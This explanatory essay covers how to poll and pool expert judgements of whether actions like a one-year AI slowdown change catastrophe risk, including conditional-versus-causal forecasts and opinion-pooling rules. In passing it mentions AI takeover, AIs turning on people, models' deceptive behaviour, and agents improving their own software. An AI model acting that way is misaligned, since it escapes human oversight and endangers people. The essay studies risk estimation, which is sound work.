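# Pooling expert judgements of how an action changes AI risk: weights by role and the limits of polls

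## What experts are asked, and who the experts are

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking knowledgeable people for numerical judgements when there is too little data to settle a question. Engineers have used it for decades to estimate the probability of rare failures, such as those in nuclear plants. Funders, AI companies and governments now use it, formally or informally, for the harder question of whether a given action, such as slowing AI development or passing a law, would raise or lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. "Catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but the wording varies between polls, so their answers are not always comparable.

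One such question that recurred in the policy debate of late 2026 was whether a one-year slowdown of frontier training (the training of the most capable new AI models) would lower the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who answers has to judge both the sign of the effect, meaning whether the slowdown raises or lowers the risk, and its size. The size matters because a cut of ten percentage points would justify far more expense than a cut of a hundredth of a point.

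People often argue publicly only about whether an action would raise or lower AI risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is right, a slowdown lowers the risk, but his argument alone is not enough to estimate by how much.

Two commenters gave numerical estimates in a 2025 exchange under Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards faster AI development, put the probability that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by around a half, or maybe a third. His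 claim was about a slightly different question, since he had in mind a longer pause that would happen only under certain conditions, and a takeover that many people might survive. His own estimate for extinction was about 6%, close to Barnett's, so people can nearly agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone and still disagree about whether a pause would help.

### Effect, level of risk and approval

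A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely someone thinks an event is. An expert who gives a catastrophe 10% thinks it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The effect of an action is a difference between two such numbers:

effect = P(catastrophe with the action) − P(catastrophe without the action)

with other causes left as they are. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% without a slowdown and 8% with one. The effect is −2 percentage points, and the minus sign means that the slowdown lowers the risk. Another expert might think that a slowdown would hand the lead to a more careless developer, and put the risk with it at 13%. For that expert the effect is +3 points.

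The condition about other causes matters because whatever causes a slowdown may also affect the risk. If a government slowed AI because an accident had frightened it, the risk would reflect the accident as well as the slowdown. The size of a fractional cut also depends on the starting risk. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at about 30%, so cutting it by a third to a half would lower it by 10 to 15 percentage points, if that figure held in the conditions Greenblatt had in mind. The same cut to a 3% risk would lower it by 1 to 1.5 points.

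The level of risk, which people in the field often call p(doom), is a single probability of catastrophe that isn't tied to any particular action. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Neither estimate determines how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 99% may well think that a year's delay would only postpone the disaster by a year. But the level of risk limits how much an action can reduce it, so someone who puts it at 4% cannot consistently believe that a pause would lower it by more than 4 percentage points.

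Survey designers know about this gap. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports what researchers thought would have gone wrong if AI did lead to catastrophe. A commenter objected that knowing experts' estimate of the chances does not show how to improve them. The survey's author agreed and explained that the survey was never meant to cover interventions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If so, any estimate of the level of risk already includes a guess about those choices.

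Occasionally one person comes close to estimating the risk both with and without an action. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he cited a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China adopted the group's plan for about a decade of slower development. He also said that under current conditions AIs were more likely than not to turn on people. The difference suggests that the plan would lower risk by at least 35 percentage points. This estimate is loose because total catastrophe and AIs turning on people are different events, and a world in which two rival governments sign such a deal probably differs from the present one in other ways too.

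Approving of an action is different from estimating how it would change AI risk. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A signature shows that a person wants those tools to exist, but not by how many points they expect the tools to reduce risk. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Public opinion has the same limitation. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), but the effect of an action on risk can't be inferred from that attitude.

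People can also oppose an action for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller AI firms object that a freeze would lock in the leading companies' market position. They may be right about that and still think a freeze would lower the risk.

Even a firm estimate of how an action changes AI risk does not settle whether to support it. *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for "effective accelerationism", a movement for faster technological progress) calculates that a pause would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%. On the same assumptions, the pause would cause 200 million additional deaths, because more people would die before advanced AI arrived. The piece concludes that whether this is a good trade-off depends on one's values. A poll with only the question "do you support a pause?" mixes that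 value judgement with the forecast of the pause's effects, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds are useful here mainly because some rules for combining experts' judgements use them instead of probabilities.

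Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If an expert gives 20% to each of fifty events and about ten happen, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If twenty-five happen, 20% was far too low. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated but uninformative.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

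In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in its standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts answered 81% and another quarter only 30%. If AI does solve one by then, an answer of 81% scores 0.19², or about 0.04, and an answer of 30% scores 0.70², or 0.49. If it doesn't, the same answers score about 0.66 and 0.09. One question is weak evidence about any one forecaster, and an average score doesn't mean much until it covers dozens of questions.

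We don't have dozens of scored forecasts for the questions that matter most here. The same review notes that experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), which makes their calibration on it hard to establish. Effects are even harder to score, because the slowdown either happens or does not, so only one of the expert's two probabilities can be checked against an outcome.

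### The groups that polls draw on

Safety teams at the companies that build frontier models test new models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, build systems to monitor them, and try to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably the models pursue what their developers intend. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include a director of "Alignment and Risk" at Meta and a researcher in "Misalignment Preparedness" at OpenAI.

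Staff at governance think tanks draft and criticise legislation, brief officials, and write reports on what a proposed rule would do. Some of this work directly concerns an AI slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* credits Anton Leicht of Carnegie with work on how the United States might pace development, and the think tank IFP with an estimate of how much distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) has helped China.

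Academic machine-learning researchers design and train models, run experiments, write papers and supervise students. They are the largest of these groups, and most of them do not work mainly on catastrophic risk. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. They typically look up how often similar events have happened before, estimate the probability of an event such as an election result or a ceasefire, and revise the estimate as news comes in.

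Independent researchers read, write and argue about long-range questions outside any large institution. Many of them study which large-scale developments and priorities matter most for humanity's future. This work has come to be known as macrostrategy research, though there is no single agreed name for it. 80,000 Hours' career profile *Macrostrategy research* (Qureshi, 2026) describes a loosely connected set of efforts to explore new issues, propose priorities and develop theories about the future people should aim for. The work in principle covers far more than AI, but the profile focuses mainly on research about the future of AI, and its clearest example is the research group Forethought.

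In the Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could probably slow down without being overtaken by China, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. An expert who accepts this argument still has to estimate how much slowing down would change the probability of catastrophe.

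80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It also describes the work as difficult. Macrostrategy researchers theorise about AI systems and political situations that do not exist yet, so they cannot easily check whether their conclusions are right. They also tend to be further from policy circles than governance researchers, and to have less say over the technology than safety staff at a major company. Yet questions such as "would a slowdown lower the risk?" are close to the centre of their research.

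These groups overlap. The profile, from April 2026, lists Joe Carlsmith among independent researchers worth following. But a month earlier, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wrote "I work at Anthropic", though he was speaking only in a personal capacity. The profile also lists "preparedness" teams at some AI companies as places to do macrostrategy research. Anyone reporting results by group therefore has to decide where such people belong.

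### Three choices in every poll

Whoever runs a poll must choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

Comparing two surveys shows how much the choice of people can matter, although the surveys also differed in other ways. In 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions went to a random 5–50% of the researchers so that the organisers could ask more questions without skewing the sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University was asked an adapted version of the question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to attend an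 event on AI risk, so they were not a random sample. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the event's organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a free answer, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

Choosing what to ask is harder for an action than for a level of risk, because the action has to be described. "Slowdown", for example, can mean very different things. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes both the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months, and a newer proposal to stop frontier training for perhaps ten years by changing which chips manufacturers produce. Even a pause by a single company can take different forms. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that the writer Scott Alexander attacked a weak version,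 and defends one in which the company moves its staff to alignment and product work during the pause and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Two experts could disagree about whether "a unilateral pause" raises or lowers risk because each pictured a different one.

The outcome experts are asked about needs the same care. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project considers a proposed rule that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A delay in months is easier to model than a change in risk, but it doesn't show how much the extra two months would improve safety.

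The way answers are combined can change the result considerably. In the 2023 survey, the median answer from 1,321 people was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are, but a minority of very high answers can pull up the mean. A reader who saw only the mean would therefore think the risk was roughly one in six rather than one in twenty. Counting every respondent equally is also a choice. If all the few dozen macrostrategy researchers had joined those 1,321 people, the median would hardly have moved, whatever they answered.

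## Asking about an action's effect rather than the level of risk

There are two main ways to ask experts how an action would change the risk. The first is to have them rate the action on a scale, for instance from "very harmful" to "very beneficial". The second is to ask for two conditional forecasts, the probability of a catastrophe given that the action happens and the probability given that it does not. Ratings are quick, but they don't show the size of the effect. The difference between the two forecasts looks like a measure of size, but it may not equal the change the action would cause, and it can even have the wrong sign.

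### Ratings from harmful to beneficial

A rating takes a few seconds, so one survey can cover dozens of actions. Ratings also suit people who are fairly sure that an action would help but have no idea whether it would cut the risk by one percentage point or five. But the words on the scale don't correspond to fixed changes in risk. One expert may call a slowdown "beneficial" if it would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, while another uses the word only for a cut of five points or more. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half a panel rates a slowdown +2 and the other half rates it −2, the mean is 0, the same as if everyone thought the slowdown would do nothing.

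Experts often disagree even about whether an action would raise or lower the risk. Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk. He wrote in 2021 that the funder struggled to find good grants, partly because it did not know which "intermediate goals" would do more good than harm. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and were divided on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. Muehlhauser thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more views.

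He explained that the value of a goal depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. Judging a goal also requires long-range forecasting, which perhaps nobody can do well. Few people shared the funder's concern with the very long-run future, and he found it hard to define research projects that others could usefully take on.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey on the problem from the think tank Rethink Priorities, which describes it in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. The survey defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health would be to develop better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about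 the field, and 107 replied. The survey asked "how they'd feel about funding going to" each of 53 potential goals. It also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, the likely date of transformative AI, and each person's overall plan for how humanity could manage the technology.

Rethink Priorities did not publish the answers. It gives a summary to people who request access and expects them to follow its rules for sharing the contents. In a comment on the forum version of the post, an author from Rethink Priorities warned that the survey may seem to have odd omissions because it predates ChatGPT.

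The question about funding is useful to a funder, but the answer mixes a judgement about the effect of achieving a goal with other judgements. A respondent might see little value in funding a goal because achieving it would barely change the risk, but also because nobody could achieve it or because it already has enough money.

"Beneficial" is also ambiguous because an action can be good for one outcome and bad for another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those forecasts could rate a slowdown as harmful overall and still believe it would lower the risk of catastrophe. Poll designers therefore have to specify which outcome a rating question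 is about.

Organisers can come closer to measuring an action's effect by asking experts for two ratings, one with the action and one without it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The results page, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, compares the severity experts expected under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations", and gives the change for each risk. This shows which risks the experts think people can reduce. But the change is for the mitigations as a whole, so organisers cannot attribute it to any single law or pause.

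### Pairs of conditional forecasts

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that year's open letter for a six-month pause, ran a two-day workshop that was an early attempt to put numbers on AI policies. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes how the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what would push the world towards each one. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then gave probabilities. About 20 people took part, but each question received only five or six answers on average.

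The workshop took place soon after programs such as Auto-GPT had begun to run language models as agents, and participants worried that such agents might repeatedly improve their own software. One policy they considered would have restricted the interfaces through which programs call a model, to stop models from calling themselves. The median forecast for this kind of self-improvement was 90% without the restriction and 67% with it. For a package that added a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models, the forecasts were 90% without the full package and 60% with it.

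Aldred concluded that raising the chance of such a policy could be valuable to anyone worried about self-improving agents. Participants gave the interface restriction a 7% chance of happening by 2027. If the 23-point gap is a true effect, a campaign that raised this chance to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by a tenth of 23 points, or 2.3 points. A funder would still need to know how much self-improvement raises the chance of catastrophe, because the outcome being forecast was self-improvement rather than catastrophe.

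In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to a more concrete danger. Its paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%.

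Participants then considered thirteen scenarios about what language models might be able to do. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's risk estimate rose to 1.5%. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%.

The institute next asked how two kinds of safeguards would change the risk in the influenza scenario. AI companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Companies that make DNA and RNA to order would be legally required to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that the new ability had added.

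The third exercise used the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies and people at policy organisations, and let invitees recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts gave complete forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

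Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute pays experts about $167 to complete it. Participants give reasons as well as numbers, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The institute weights the answers so that the mix of experts they represent matches its original lists. In the first survey, 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, or worked on related subjects. Giving this group less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

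For many questions, the panel forecasts an outcome under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, but almost all scientific breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a forecaster who assumes rapid progress still has to guess whether governments and companies would restrict its use.

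Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event or series of events that, within five years, kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The table gives the experts' median probability that AI will cause one.

| By the end of | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
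|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the last row as a five-fold increase in risk, which is an increase of 8 points. The gap between two medians may not equal the gap between a typical expert's own two estimates, a problem the next section covers. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether any disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

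Two groups can change their risk estimates by similar ratios but very different numbers of percentage points. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters forecast extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. When the forecasters assumed that AI progress had sped up three-fold, both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions. But the median superforecaster had started below 0.5% on every event, and the median expert above 18%, so only the experts' answers rose by many percentage points.

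### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

In an invented case, nobody knows whether advanced AI is very dangerous or fairly safe. A government with some inside information is considering a safety policy, and is much more likely to adopt it if AI is dangerous.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in this world | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the policy | 30% | 2% |
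| Risk of catastrophe with the policy | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the government adopts the policy | 80% | 10% |

The policy lowers the risk of catastrophe in both worlds, so it is clearly good in that respect. We can see what conditional forecasts would show by imagining 1,000 possible worlds, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe.

The government adopts the policy in 160 of the dangerous worlds and 80 of the safe ones, or 240 in all. Catastrophe occurs in 20% of the 160 and 1% of the 80, for an average total of 32.8. The probability of catastrophe given that the government adopts the policy is therefore 32.8/240, or 13.7%.

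That leaves 760 worlds without the policy, 40 of them dangerous and 720 safe. Catastrophe occurs in 30% of the dangerous worlds and 2% of the safe ones, or 26.4 worlds on average. The probability of catastrophe given no policy is 26.4/760, or 3.5%.

An expert who understood the situation perfectly would therefore answer 13.7% and 3.5%. Anyone who subtracted the second answer from the first would conclude that the policy raises the risk by about 10 points.

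The policy's effect is the difference between the risk if all 1,000 worlds had the policy and the risk if none did. If all had it, there would be 40 catastrophes in the dangerous worlds and 8 in the safe ones, a risk of 4.8%. If none had it, there would be 60 and 16, a risk of 7.6%. The policy therefore lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points.

The conditional forecasts go wrong because they compare different mixtures of worlds. Two thirds of the worlds with the policy are dangerous, compared with about one in nineteen of the worlds without it. Learning that the government has adopted the policy is therefore evidence that we are in a dangerous world, even though the policy itself helps.

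Writers on prediction markets have often warned against treating a conditional probability as a measure of an action's effect. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition is not met, so the price reflects the probability of the outcome given that condition. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares the mistake to confusing correlation with causation. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives a light-hearted example in which an imaginary law is associated with a rise from 5% to 10% in the chance that Crocs shoes become very popular. The law may have no effect on sales, because the president might sign it only after early signs of a boom.

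The same piece uses standard notation for this distinction. P(catastrophe | policy) is the probability of catastrophe given that we observe the policy, and P(catastrophe | do(policy)) is the probability if someone intervenes to bring the policy about. In the invented case, these are 13.7% and 4.8%. The effect of an action is a difference between two "do" probabilities.

Danger probably does prompt AI policy. Aldred reports that workshop participants gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the US would limit the computing power used to train AI, but a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. If so, worlds with strict AI laws will tend to be ones where something has already gone wrong, and conditional forecasts will make the laws look worse than they are.

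The bias can also run the other way. Suppose only unusually competent governments pass a certain law, and these governments also handle AI better in general. Worlds with the law would then be safer partly because their governments are more competent, and conditional forecasts would make the law look better than it is. Either bias could affect the workshop's figures of 90% and 67%. A world that adopted a policy with only a 7% chance of adoption would be unusual, and participants may have pictured its people as unusually frightened or unusually careful.

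This problem affects the biological study less where it deals with safeguards. Participants were asked to assume the same AI ability with and without them, which held fixed the most obvious common cause of danger and regulation. Some doubt remains, because a country that requires DNA companies to screen orders may also have other good protections, or may have passed the law after an attack.

The study's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret as an effect. Most participants did not expect AI to match top virologists on the test until after 2030, and the scenario had it happening by early 2026. Anyone who accepted this premise would also have had to accept that AI was advancing faster than expected, probably in other dangerous skills as well. (OpenAI's o3 model had in fact already matched the virologists by April 2025.)

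A follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, has an even clearer example. Forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found that AI access improved results five-fold, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The trial result would only be evidence of how much the models already help, not a cause of outbreaks, so suppressing the trial would not make anyone safer.

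### What the 2% and 10% can show

The same caution applies to the figures from Wave 9. The panel compared a world where AI progress turns out to be slow with one where it turns out to be rapid, so the 8-point gap is not an estimate of what deliberately slowing AI down would achieve.

Progress could be rapid because AI is easier to improve than most people thought, because companies and countries are racing, or because governments have declined to regulate. Each might raise the risk even if progress were slower. For example, if AI is easy to improve, many groups may be able to build dangerous systems, and a slowdown at the leading companies would not change that. The 8 points would then overstate the benefit of slowing down.

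The estimates could also understate how much a slowdown would reduce risk. Progress might be slow because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or because of a serious AI accident. These scenarios have dangers of their own, which may have raised the experts' 2% estimate. A deliberate, well-planned slowdown could be safer than the scenarios the experts had in mind.

The size of the change in progress also matters. Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau close to 2025 abilities. A one-year slowdown starting at the end of 2026 might make rapid progress slightly less rapid, but it would not produce that plateau. Comparing the two extreme scenarios therefore doesn't show how much risk the slowdown would remove. The comparison also doesn't show who would slow down, which could matter a great deal if the pause applied only to the United States.

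The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The median expert does associate rapid progress with much more danger, and the written reasons include a causal explanation, that people would have less time to adapt. So the results give some support to the view that slowing down would lower the risk, but they are weak evidence about the size of the reduction and weaker still about any particular policy.

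### Wording a question about cause and effect

The simplest remedy is to ask for the effect directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to predict the marginal effect of six policies on economic growth and on the share of people in the labour force. Participants answered once with no assumption about AI and once assuming rapid progress. They said separately whether they supported each policy, which keeps the forecast apart from approval. The same design would work for asking how an action changes the risk of catastrophe.

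But an expert who is asked for "the effect" may still imagine the policy arriving in the usual way, after a scare. The question can prevent this by giving a reason for the policy that has nothing to do with danger, such as a lottery. A question about the one-year slowdown might run as follows:

> Imagine that on 1 March 2027 a random draw decides whether every company in the United States must, for one year, stop training models more capable than its current best. Everything up to that day is the same whichever way the draw goes. What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if the draw imposes the halt? What is that probability if the draw does not impose it?

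A lottery works because it gives dangerous and safe worlds the same chance of getting the policy. If the government in the invented case had tossed a coin, 20% of the worlds with the policy would have been dangerous, and so would 20% of those without it. The conditional forecasts would have been 4.8% and 7.6%, which are the right answers.

The draw fixes only what comes before the decision. China might respond to an American halt by speeding up or by agreeing to a halt of its own, and either reaction would be part of the American halt's effect. Experts told to "hold everything else equal" could wrongly leave such reactions out, so it is worth telling them to count whatever the halt would lead to.

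Organisers could instead ask each expert for the components and do the arithmetic themselves. They would ask how likely it is that AI is very dangerous, and what the risk would be with and without the policy in the dangerous world and in the safe one. Averaging each risk across the two worlds, weighted by their probabilities, gives the two "do" probabilities, as in the invented case. This takes more questions, and it works only if the worlds capture the main things that influence both the policy and the risk, but it shows where experts differ. Two people may agree that a halt would cut the risk by a third in a dangerous world but disagree about how likely that world is.

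The economist Robin Hanson suggests another remedy in *Conditional Markets*, his slides on prediction markets, which call the problem "decision selection bias". He proposes letting insiders trade and making the time of the decision clear. If the people who know what the government knows have already traded, the price includes their information, and the decision reveals little new. A poll could apply the same idea by giving the experts the same evidence as the officials and asking them just before the decision. This is hard to arrange when the evidence is secret or when nobody knows whether a decision will come, so the lottery wording is easier to use for most questions about AI policy.

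## Combining judgements into one number

An opinion pool is a rule for combining several experts' probabilities into one, which is usually what the organisers of a survey want to report. A question about an action produces two lists of probabilities, one for the risk with the action and one for the risk without it. The choice of rule can determine whether the panel as a whole appears to think the action raises or lowers the risk.

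### Three common rules

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability and w₁ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1, and if they are all equal the result is the ordinary mean.

The logarithmic pool does something similar with odds. For a yes-or-no event it raises each expert's odds to the power of the expert's weight and multiplies the results:

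pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. For two experts with equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which explains the name. If there are more than two outcomes, the rule takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so they add to 100%.

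The third rule is the median, which for an even number of experts is the point halfway between the two middle answers.

The rules often give similar results. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The linear pool is 50%, the logarithmic pool 49% and the median 60%. If the third epidemiologist gets a weight of only a fifth, because her work is not directly on polio, the linear pool falls to 46%. (The next section covers where unequal weights come from.)

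The results differ much more when some answers are close to zero. If one expert answers 50% and another 0.1%, the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. Estimates of the risk from AI range from "effectively zero" to 99%. If we write "effectively zero" as 0.01%, the logarithmic pool of those two estimates is 9%. If we write it as 0.0001%, the pool is 1%. The linear pool is about 50% in both cases. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero unless someone else answers 100%, so organisers who use it have to replace zeros with a small number, and their choice affects the result.

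### What each rule preserves

When exactly one of several events must happen, their pooled probabilities should total 100%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events and three experts. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives each event a third, for a total of 100%. The logarithmic pool, applied to each event separately, gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The median is furthest off, giving each event 25%, for a total of 75%.

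With the logarithmic pool, pooling all three events at once and rescaling fixes the total, but the answer then depends on how the organisers divide up the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. If the question separates heavy rain from light rain, and the forecasters disagree about which is more likely, the pooled chance of no rain rises above 50%.

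The same thing can happen with catastrophe, and the change can be large. Suppose one expert gives 9% to an AI takeover and 1% to a catastrophe from human misuse of AI, and another gives 1% and 9%. Both put the total risk at 10%. The logarithmic pool is 10% if the organisers ask only about the total risk, but 6.25% if they ask about the two routes separately, because this pool gives a lot of weight to each expert's low probability for the route the other thinks more likely. The linear pool is 10% either way.

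The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool. Suppose two experts put the risk at 40% and 1%. Then a serious AI accident happens, and both agree that this is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should multiply their odds by four, which takes them to 73% and 3.9%. The linear pool of these new answers is 38%, but if the organisers instead updated the old linear pool of 20.5%, they would get 51%. The logarithmic pool is 25% whether the updating happens before or after the pooling. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that when news rules out one of several outcomes, the logarithmic pool also preserves the ratios between the pooled probabilities of the remaining outcomes.

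Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, warn that when the order matters, someone could change the group's answer by choosing when to disclose information. Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried, because they argue that an expert who thought the evidence likely before it arrived deserves more weight. They cite a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa that fits this idea. In the example, the first expert should have thought the accident about twice as likely as the second did. Raising the first expert's weight from 50% to 68% to reflect that makes the linear pool of the new answers 51% as well.

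The median passes the updating test when an odd number of experts answer a yes-or-no question. If everyone multiplies their odds by four, the same person is still in the middle. But medians don't add up, as the example of A, B and C shows.

No pooling rule meets every condition we might want. Dietrich and List explain that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools make the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the experts' probabilities for that event and match those probabilities when all the experts agree. Yet a linear pool always gives the same result whether the experts' judgements are pooled before or after updating only if one expert has all the weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) mentions a reply by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who thought people were asking too much of these rules. A pooled probability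 need not behave like one person's belief, because no single person holds it.

Both kinds of pool can also make two events dependent when all the experts agree that they are independent. Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, discuss a coin whose chance of heads might be 10% or 50%. If one expert believes 10% and another 50%, they give two heads in a row probabilities of 1% and 25%. An equally weighted linear pool gives 30% for one head and 13% for two, but two heads would have a probability of 9% if the tosses were independent. Dietrich and List doubt that preserving independence always matters, since events can be independent by accident, but think it worth doing when the independence reflects the experts' understanding of causes.

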